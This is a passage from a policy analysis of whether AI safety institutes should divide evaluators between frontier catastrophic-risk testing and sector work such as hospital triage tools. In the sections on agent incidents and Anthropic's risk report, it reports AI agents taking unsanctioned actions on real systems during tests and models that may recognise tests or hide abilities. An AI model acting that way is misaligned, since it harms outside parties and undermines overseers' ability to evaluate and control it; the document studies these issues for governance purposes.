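The institutes also did little to carry out these aims. Neither appears to have given hospitals, courts or banks a test that they relied on, so those organisations had little reason to defend the institutes. A broad mission statement offers weak protection, but nobody has yet tested the stronger argument, that organisations will fight to keep an institute whose work in their sector is useful to them.

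A security focus has had mixed results too. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls UK AISI the only well-resourced institute, and the institute lists "Backing from No. 10" among its advantages. But the government committed £100 million to it while its aims were still broad, so the security focus can't explain that money. The American centre has concentrated on security since mid-2025, and its budget is still $10 million.

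A security focus has also not made either body clearly independent. Senior officials from the American centre will reportedly answer to the White House, which wants American AI companies to succeed. UK AISI's close work with developers probably improves its tests, but it also gives the institute more reason to avoid offending them. Any institute that tests unreleased models will have this problem unless it has a legal right to access them.

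We can't tell from two or three cases whether the remit caused any of this. If governments narrowed half of all institutes within their first two years, regardless of remit, there would be a one-in-four chance that they narrowed both of two broad institutes and, if there were three, a one-in-eight chance that they narrowed them all.

Even those figures hold only if the cases are independent, which they weren't. Axios (2025) connected the British change of name with the Trump administration's turn away from safety as a main goal. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that week that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. British ministers had reason to please Washington whatever their institute was working on. If one political shift explains what happened in both countries, the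 two should be counted as a single case.

Neither country had a second institute that worked only on security from the start, so we can't tell whether the Trump administration would have left such an institute alone. A fair count would also include institutes that kept their broad remits, as Japan's seems to have done.

India could eventually provide better evidence. If its banks and hospitals come to depend on tests that the institute drafts with their regulators, and a later government tries to cut the institute's budget, the outcome should show how much having those allies helps the institute.

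## Does sector work divert scarce experts from catastrophic risks?

An institute can win hospitals and banks as allies only by giving them evaluators' time that it could otherwise spend testing frontier models. Supporters of a narrow remit see this as the main drawback of sector work. They argue that few people can test whether a model could help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, and that governments can't easily hire more of them. They add that nobody outside government has both the same access to unreleased models and the security clearance to use classified knowledge. Because they consider the harms these evaluators might prevent far larger than those from a wrong dose or an invented court case, they conclude that each hour of the evaluators' time does more good when spent on catastrophic risks.

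### Can governments hire more testers?

Britain has hired better than the argument implies. UK AISI pays less than private companies but has still recruited top technical people, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Its early access to new models probably helps, since few employers outside the AI companies can offer that. If so, sector work could make hiring harder as well as take up staff time, because researchers who accept lower pay to study unreleased models might not accept it to check legal citations.

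The American centre has had more trouble keeping staff. It lost two directors in 2026, the second after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). ABC News reports that other staff have left too. But political upheaval and a $10 million budget may explain much of this. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The US could probably hire more evaluators if Congress paid for them and the administration did not interfere with their work.

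Experts are still scarce in the short run, because recruiting, vetting and training an evaluator takes months and a company may release its next model in weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to have a wider mandate that includes helping to build a British industry of private AI testers, but they warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset".

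### How much frontier work there is

Published releases are only part of the testing workload. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a model could still cause harm inside the company. Models with public weights also need tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

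Suppose six developers each produce a major model every three months, or 24 models a year in total. If testing each model for catastrophic risks takes ten evaluators three weeks, the year's testing would take 720 person-weeks, or 16 people working 45 weeks each. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could do this and still have most of its people free. An institute with a dozen staff couldn't, even if it did no sector work.

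However, running existing tests is easier than developing new ones, which evaluators need because capable models make the old ones obsolete. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. It solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks, and relied partly on past trends to judge that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

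Anthropic has the same problem. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models score too highly for the tests to be informative. Replacing them takes people who could do several weeks of difficult research themselves, who are much scarcer than people who can run a finished test.

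It is harder to establish how long governments get to test a model before release. CBS News reported that the White House's voluntary framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't check what it allowed. That month the White House also asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay of that length could make little difference to a team writing a medical standard, but it could take up much of the time testers have between a model's completion and its release.

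### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report assessed the danger from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models up to mid-July as low, compared with very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

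The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says the reviewers questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes.

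The review gives some support to both sides. If the risk was low in July 2026, an institute could have lent a few evaluators to a hospital then without much danger. But a reassurance based on what models can't do will stop holding as they improve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

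More staff would help only if they did the right work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and sees no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Twenty more people running the same tests would add little. An institute should be most reluctant to assign people to a project on legal citations if they could invent a better measurement, because even a few such people might add a great deal.

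### The agent incidents of 2026

During 2026 several companies and testers found that AI agents had gone beyond their test environments and acted without permission on other people's systems. Moody (2026) counted three major incidents by early September. One happened at UK AISI. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs there, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice in hacking tests but no longer is.

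Investigating such incidents takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in transcripts it had missed, so it widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of those for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need about 90 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic had its model Claude review them instead, and found no further cases as serious.

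AI can therefore ease the shortage of experts, though someone still has to judge how far to trust one model's review of another's behaviour. The incidents also show that mistakes in frontier testing can do damage. An institute that moved too many people to sector work might run its remaining hacking tests less safely.

Some of these mistakes had little to do with rare expertise. In Anthropic's four cases, the test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. The Next Web reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Noticing that a filter is off doesn't require training in microbiology. Some frontier work is ordinary reliability engineering, and governments can hire more people who do that.

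### Who else has access?

The claim that nobody else has the access an institute has was more convincing before 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies took part. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

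Private access has limits too. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR and UK AISI both depend on the companies' goodwill, so neither has secure access.

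Governments keep a clearer advantage in work that involves secrets. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological uplift and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A cleared specialist can compare evidence like this with classified intelligence, which METR generally can't do. Moving that specialist to a medical project would be a serious loss to work on catastrophic risks. Moving someone who studies misalignment would be a smaller loss, at least at companies that have let capable outsiders in.

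### How much larger are the harms?

Medical errors are far more common than catastrophes, but each does far less harm. About 80 million American adults use chatbots for health information, according to a poll that *CARE-Bench* cites. Suppose bad advice killed one in 100,000 of them each year, or 800 people. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing eight million people would have the same expected toll. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year.

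Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster well enough to choose between those figures. People who also count the loss of future generations would give even more weight to a disaster that threatened human survival.

How much an institute can reduce a harm matters as much as the size of the harm. If a medical test led companies to prevent a tenth of the 800 deaths, it would save 80 people a year. To match that, frontier testing would have to reduce the higher chance of disaster by one part in a thousand, or the lower chance by a tenth. The claim about larger harms is therefore plausible but far from certain, and it still doesn't settle how to divide a team.

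### Dividing 100 people

Even if catastrophic-risk work is worth much more in total than sector work, an extra hour of it may be worth less than an extra hour of sector work. The first few people on a team that tests for weapons risks can cover the most obvious dangers, so the hundredth has less to add.

Take an institute with 100 staff, of whom s do sector work and 100 − s do frontier work. Assume that benefits grow with the logarithm of each team's size, so that every doubling of a team adds the same amount. Give sector work 10% of the total weight and frontier work 90%. The value of the institute's work is then

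V = 0.9 ln(100 − s) + 0.1 ln(s)

The best division is the one at which moving another person in either direction would gain nothing. At that point, one more person adds as much to either team:

0.1 / s = 0.9 / (100 − s)

Multiplying out gives 100 − s = 9s, so s = 10. The institute should put ten people on sector work.

Now suppose there is skill transfer, and each sector worker also provides half as much frontier benefit as a frontier worker. The total frontier effort is (100 − s) + 0.5s, or 100 − 0.5s, and the value becomes

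V = 0.9 ln(100 − 0.5s) + 0.1 ln(s)

Moving someone to sector work now costs only half a frontier worker, so the condition is

0.1 / s = 0.45 / (100 − 0.5s)

This gives 10 − 0.05s = 0.45s, so s = 20. In general, if sector work has weight w and skills transfer at rate t, the best value of s is 100w / (1 − t), up to a maximum of 100.

| Weight on sector work | Sector staff with no skill transfer | Sector staff with half transfer |
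|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60 |

The dispute is over the weights, which are assumptions. A weight of 10% means that doubling the frontier team would be worth nine times as much as doubling the sector team. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely might choose 1%, and someone who doubts it might choose 30%. The algebra can't determine who is right. Assuming half transfer is probably too generous for UK AISI, because its evaluators can learn most of the same skills from frontier work.

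The logarithm also favours sector work because ln(s) falls without limit as s approaches zero, so the best number of sector staff under the formula is always above zero. That would be reasonable only if nobody else did the work. If regulators and private companies already provide as much useful testing as k institute staff would, the sector term becomes 0.1 ln(k + s). With no skill transfer, the best number is 10 − 0.9k, which falls to about five or six when k is 5 and to zero when k reaches about 11. A government should find out what others are already doing before it assigns staff to sector work.

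Small mistakes in dividing the staff do little damage. In the original example, where assigning ten people would be best, assigning 20 does about as much damage as losing four of the 100 staff, and assigning only one does about as much as losing 13. An institute can therefore act on a rough guess about the weights, as long as the guess isn't wrong by a factor of ten.

### Which objections defeat the argument

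Frequent moderate harms from bad advice in medicine, law and finance may add up to a large total. This weakens the argument that sector work diverts scarce experts from catastrophic risks, because it raises the weight given to sector work, perhaps from 1% to 10%. Rejecting the argument would require evidence of how many people bad advice harms and how much an institute's test would help. Published error rates don't provide that evidence, because most wrong answers hurt nobody and some users would have got worse advice elsewhere.

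Severe harm may also come from ordinary deployments. None of the 2026 test incidents needed a malicious user, and a company might give a similar agent control of payments or patient records. Watching such an agent carry out long, routine tasks is both sector work and frontier work, so it doesn't divert experts from catastrophic risks. This overlap exists only for agents that could do serious damage if they acted without permission. The concern about diverting experts still applies to testing a chatbot that gives tenants wrong answers about eviction, because the chatbot has no access to anything it could damage.

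Sector specialists are mostly different people from weapons and cyber specialists, so hiring a pharmacist doesn't take a microbiologist away from the weapons team. But both kinds of testing need engineers, statisticians and managers. If a medical project has six doctors and pharmacists and four evaluation engineers, it takes up to four people from catastrophic-risk testing, rather than ten. That substantially weakens the argument that sector work diverts scarce experts, although four engineers could be a third of the staff at a small institute.

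The diversion argument fails completely if new money is available only for sector work and covers everyone the work needs. Suppose a health ministry offers to fund ten posts, including the engineers, and would otherwise spend the money on something unrelated to AI. Refusing the offer wouldn't give the frontier team any more staff time. The institute would still have to recruit the engineers from outside, and from a pool large enough that the two teams weren't competing for the same candidates. The finance ministry would also have to leave the institute's core budget alone, because cutting it by the cost of the ten posts would leave the frontier team paying for the medical project.

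## Ways to divide the work

A health ministry that paid for ten new posts would still have to decide who should employ the evaluators. They could join the AI safety institute, the medicines regulator, a university or a private testing company. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed five main arrangements:

- One institute does both kinds of work.
- The institute tests only frontier models, and sector regulators build their own testing teams.
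- The institute concentrates on frontier models but lends regulators its methods and staff.
- A central hub coordinates testers in each sector.
- Private companies do the testing, and a public body accredits them.

### A triage assistant gets a new model

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort arriving patients by urgency. The vendor built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model. When that company retires the model and the vendor switches to the new version, the hospital wants to know whether the assistant is still safe, because the new model may miss more heart attacks even if it is better at most things.

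A hospital can efficiently check whether a new version of an AI system is worse than the old one by running both on the same past cases and looking at where they disagree. Suppose doctors have agreed that 1,000 past cases were emergencies. The old version missed 20 and the new one misses 30. Both missed the same 12, so the old version alone missed 8 and the new one alone missed 18. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the hospital would have reason to worry but no proof that the new version is worse. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, finding 1,000 emergencies means going through 20,000 records.

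At ten minutes per case, the doctors would need about 170 hours to agree on the right answers, though they could reuse the cases after the next update. If fifty hospitals each built their own set, they would need about 8,300 hours in total. Sharing one set would save nearly all of that time, but someone would have to keep it secret from developers. Each hospital would also need a short check of its own, because the assistant has to work with local records and staff.

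Someone has to decide how many extra missed emergencies are acceptable, because the comparison can't show that. They have to set a margin, such as half a percentage point above the old version's rate, and weigh it against benefits such as shorter waits.

| Arrangement | Who tests the update | Who sets the acceptable error rate | Who can stop its use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute for both | The institute | The medicines regulator, or the institute if the law allows | The regulator, the hospital and possibly the institute | Taxpayers or an industry levy |
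| Frontier-only institute | The regulator's own team | The regulator | The regulator or the hospital | Taxpayers and vendors' fees |
| Institute that lends methods and staff | The regulator or the vendor, with the institute's method | The regulator | The regulator or the hospital | The institute for the method, the vendor for each test |
| Hub with sector spokes | A university or testing centre | The regulator, starting from a central draft | The regulator or the hospital | Government grants, at least at first |
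| Accredited private testing | A private company | The regulator, or the accrediting body if no regulator has acted | The regulator or the hospital, while the tester can only refuse a certificate | The vendor, which may pass on the cost |

The hospital can always switch the assistant off, and the medicines regulator can usually order it off the market if it counts as a medical device. The arrangements differ mainly in who tests the assistant and who pays for the testing.

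### One institute for both

Japan's institute comes closest to this arrangement, since it has a healthcare working group and takes part in joint tests of advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposal for Britain would go further by letting both UK AISI and the regulators block unsafe products. They might start by testing AI tools that the government was piloting. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, which is more than UK AISI's whole budget.

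The hospital would benefit from what the institute already knew about the new model. For example, if the frontier team had found before release that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the medical team could disguise its test cases from the start.

The main weakness of giving one institute both jobs is that a new model creates work for both teams at once. The frontier team has to test the model before release, and within weeks every vendor that used the old version may want to switch. The frontier work has a deadline and ministers' attention, so the medical testing will probably wait. The institute could protect its medical team with a separate budget and separate managers, but it would then be close to running two institutes.

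### A frontier institute, and regulators with their own testers

Britain's institute focuses on security and leaves medical accuracy to others. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more formal division of work for the US. The American centre, then called CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models for severe risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI that speeds up its own development. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to put these models through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

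OpenAI would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them mild. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases.

OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another evaluation. That makes sense for weapons risks, because a small update will rarely add much dangerous ability. But a small update can make a triage assistant slightly less cautious, which can move many patients into a less urgent category. The hospital therefore needs to retest the assistant after updates that a frontier institute could reasonably ignore. Even when the institute does test the new model, its tests of hacking ability don't measure how well the model assesses patients with chest pain.

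The medicines regulator would have to do that work with its own evaluators. The advantage is that evaluators who find a problem would work for the body that can act on it, and could consult its doctors.

The arrangement fails if regulators can't hire. Six regulators with five evaluators each would need 30 people and would compete with the institute to hire the engineers among them. Financial regulators that charge fees could probably afford a team. Most bodies that oversee lawyers couldn't, and they have little power over general chatbots. Bank customers might then have well-tested tools while tenants seeking legal help had none.

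### An institute that lends methods and staff

Under the third arrangement, the institute helps regulators test but leaves the decisions to them. Two of its engineers might spend six weeks with the medicines regulator writing software that compares the old and new versions of a triage assistant. That would take the institute 12 person-weeks, and the regulator could run the software itself after every later update.

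NIST already provides methods in this way. A group of hospitals could plan the comparison with NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon method, which has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The hospitals would still have to decide for themselves how many missed emergencies were too many.

Regulators may never use what the institute lends, especially if they have no engineer to maintain the software. The institute may also recall its staff early when an important frontier model arrives.

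#### What the AI Action Plan asked of NIST

The Trump administration asked for much of this kind of help in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. These would bring companies, officials and academics together to develop national standards faster, and would measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The plan also called for NIST's evaluation work to support places where companies could try out AI tools under regulators such as the FDA. NIST would also publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations.

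A hospital triage assistant that let nurses see 20% more patients an hour would do well on a measure of productivity even if it missed more emergencies.

Progress on the sector tasks has been slow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found few concrete details about how the administration would carry out the plan's evaluation provisions. Since then NIST has published the TEVV-Athlon draft, which fits the request for guidelines fairly well. In July 2026 NIST also started its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. CAISI's listening sessions on barriers to adoption could still lead to work on healthcare, but the plan doesn't appear to have produced a national standard for healthcare AI so far.

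NIST had plenty of other work from the same plan. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists tasks including national security evaluations, tests of Chinese models for censorship, and standards for high-security data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the Commerce Department can't carry out the plan with its existing structures. It proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff. If it didn't hire its evaluators from CAISI, such a centre could lend them to a medicines regulator without reducing CAISI's staff.

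#### Slow standards and fast specifications

Someone also has to keep an institute's methods up to date after it lends them. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi propose a way to share this job. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and in that time the hospital's vendor could change models several times.

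Under one proposal, traditional standards bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are well-established problems on which experts can agree. These bodies would mostly write standards for procedures and management. Faster groups, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would handle "leading-edge" issues by writing detailed specifications, for example of how to run a particular test. The two would work as partners, with the specifications filling in what the standards leave open. So far, two industry groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal links with the international committees on AI standards, but the institutes' links appear weak.

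For AI used in triage, an ISO standard could require vendors to warn hospitals before changing a model, rerun an agreed test, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails. These rules would make sense whichever model the vendor used. The test cases and the software that marks the answers go out of date much faster than the rules, so an institute or consortium should maintain them.

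Some of the experts interviewed also warned that a certificate for a constantly changing model might lose its value soon after the vendor gets it. They thought it may be better to certify the vendor. A hospital could then rely on evidence that the vendor tests every update properly, though it would still want to see the latest test results.

Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models and don't claim their case is representative. Fairness is harder to standardise than accuracy. One interviewee noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain, whereas a missed heart attack is an error in both countries. Even for accuracy, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many beds and ambulances a country has.

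The faster groups may also be less representative. Interviewees complained that technology companies can pay people to work on standards full time, while experts from civil society struggle to find five hours a week. Consortia work even more closely with AI companies than the traditional bodies do. If a consortium wrote the triage specification, doctors and patients could have less influence than they would at ISO, which is a good reason to give the job to a public institute.

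### A hub with sector spokes

In the fourth arrangement, testers work permanently in each sector and a small central body coordinates them, as India plans. In Agarwal and Nene's version, regulators also decide which critical uses need stricter checks, standards bodies write the definitions, and universities and companies help work out how to test. For the triage assistant, a medical school and a nearby engineering institute might run the comparison together.

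The hub may be most useful after the update. Agarwal and Nene propose a national system for AI incidents in which each sector collects its own reports in a common format. Suppose 40 hospitals switch to the new model and each misses one more emergency than usual that month. Each hospital might attribute it to chance, but anyone who saw all 40 reports would suspect the model and could warn other sectors that use it.

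Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that their framework depends on a lot of coordination between agencies. The medical school might finish its test before the standards body agrees on what counts as a missed emergency, while the regulator waits for both. Grants are another weak point because academics get credit for new findings, so a university that has published one triage study has little reason to repeat it after every update. The hub would need to pay for routine testing as a service, separately from research.

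### Private testers with public accreditation

The fifth arrangement already exists in Europe, where independent bodies check many medical devices before sale. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as requiring an external assessment before companies can sell AI for high-risk uses, including decisions about medical care.

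Private testing can grow with demand. If 200 vendors change models in the same month, testing companies have a reason to hire more people, and the vendors pay for the tests. But a vendor that chooses its own tester may choose a lenient one, so a testing company that often fails its clients' products will probably lose clients.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) addresses this problem by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign each company an auditor, so the triage vendor would still help pay for testing but couldn't pick the tester.

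Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the plan, prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a White House that could pressure government testers could also pressure a federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns private ones. They also write that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on testers that companies select, but this overlooks the work of the American and British institutes.

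When participation is voluntary, a vendor that expects a bad result can stay out. Hospitals could fix much of this problem by buying only from vendors that take part.

The clearinghouse would also have to accredit auditors separately for each field. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests assessors should have a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. Those requirements are sensible for testing a frontier model, but a company could meet both without employing anyone who has worked in an emergency department.

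#### Who would test what under the American bills

Private testing probably suits hospital products better than frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Medicine has many more vendors, and Europe already has companies that certify medical products. Yet American lawmakers have mostly proposed private testing for frontier models.

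*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Proposal | Who would test frontier models | What the government would decide |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models |
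| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Safety standards, and whether to block a release |

The July version of the first bill would have a senior Commerce official license and oversee the verifiers, according to an official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). King supports this approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes, whereas Congress would have to amend detailed standards written into law. Fathom, which also supports the bill, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

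Frontier developers may have to hire private testers before Congress votes on any of this. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given the developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Among the states, CSIS found that Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills before passing them.

None of these frontier proposals is designed to answer the hospital's question. CSIS found that American state bills set high thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An assistant that misses one more emergency in every hundred harms patients one at a time, so no single incident would reach those thresholds.

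The bills could still affect the hospital by changing how many evaluators are free to help its regulator. If the SAFE AI Act put five government evaluators in each of five companies, it would use 25 of the 40 that the American centre could afford on its $10 million. The centre would then have few to lend unless Congress gave it more money. Under the other two bills, private companies would do more of the testing, but they would recruit from the same pool of engineers.

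An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved it out of NIST to run the verification system, according to LawAI. The money would have helped a great deal, but the move might have made lending harder, because NIST's other staff write much of the general guidance that hospitals and regulators can use.

### Which arrangement suits which country

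A country with frontier developers, such as the US or Britain, should keep most of its institute's testers on frontier models and lend methods to regulators. Few other governments can get the same access to those models, and lending methods takes little staff time. For the triage assistant, the institute would supply the comparison software and perhaps a statistician for a few weeks. The medicines regulator would set the margin, an accredited company would run the test, and the vendor would pay. The US can do this with less disruption than Britain because NIST already has staff outside its AI centre who write general testing methods. Britain would have to lend people from UK AISI or build a small team elsewhere in government.

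A country with strong regulators but no frontier developers, such as Australia, should put most of its new evaluators inside those regulators or close to them. The regulators already have legal powers and doctors, and mainly lack people who can design the tests. If several regulators need help, a shared hub can keep them from each writing the same software. The country still needs a few frontier specialists to interpret other institutes' results, test models with public weights and advise ministers in an emergency. It should be wary of copying Britain's institute, because developers have less reason to show their unreleased models to Australia than to Britain. EU members can leave much of this frontier work to the AI Office.

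A country with neither can't staff any of the five arrangements properly. It should accept a trusted foreign regulator's approval of the triage assistant, as many small medicines regulators already do with drugs, and focus on what that approval doesn't cover. An assistant that does well with American patients might dismiss a fever as minor in a place where malaria is common, or misunderstand symptoms described in a local language.

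The health ministry in such a country may have little power over a foreign vendor except as a customer. Its contract could require the vendor to announce every update and keep the old version available for 60 days while local doctors test the new one on 300 emergency cases. This test would catch only large problems, since even 300 correct answers out of 300 can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The vendor might also refuse such terms for a small order, so neighbouring countries that share a language would do better to run the test together and negotiate as one buyer.
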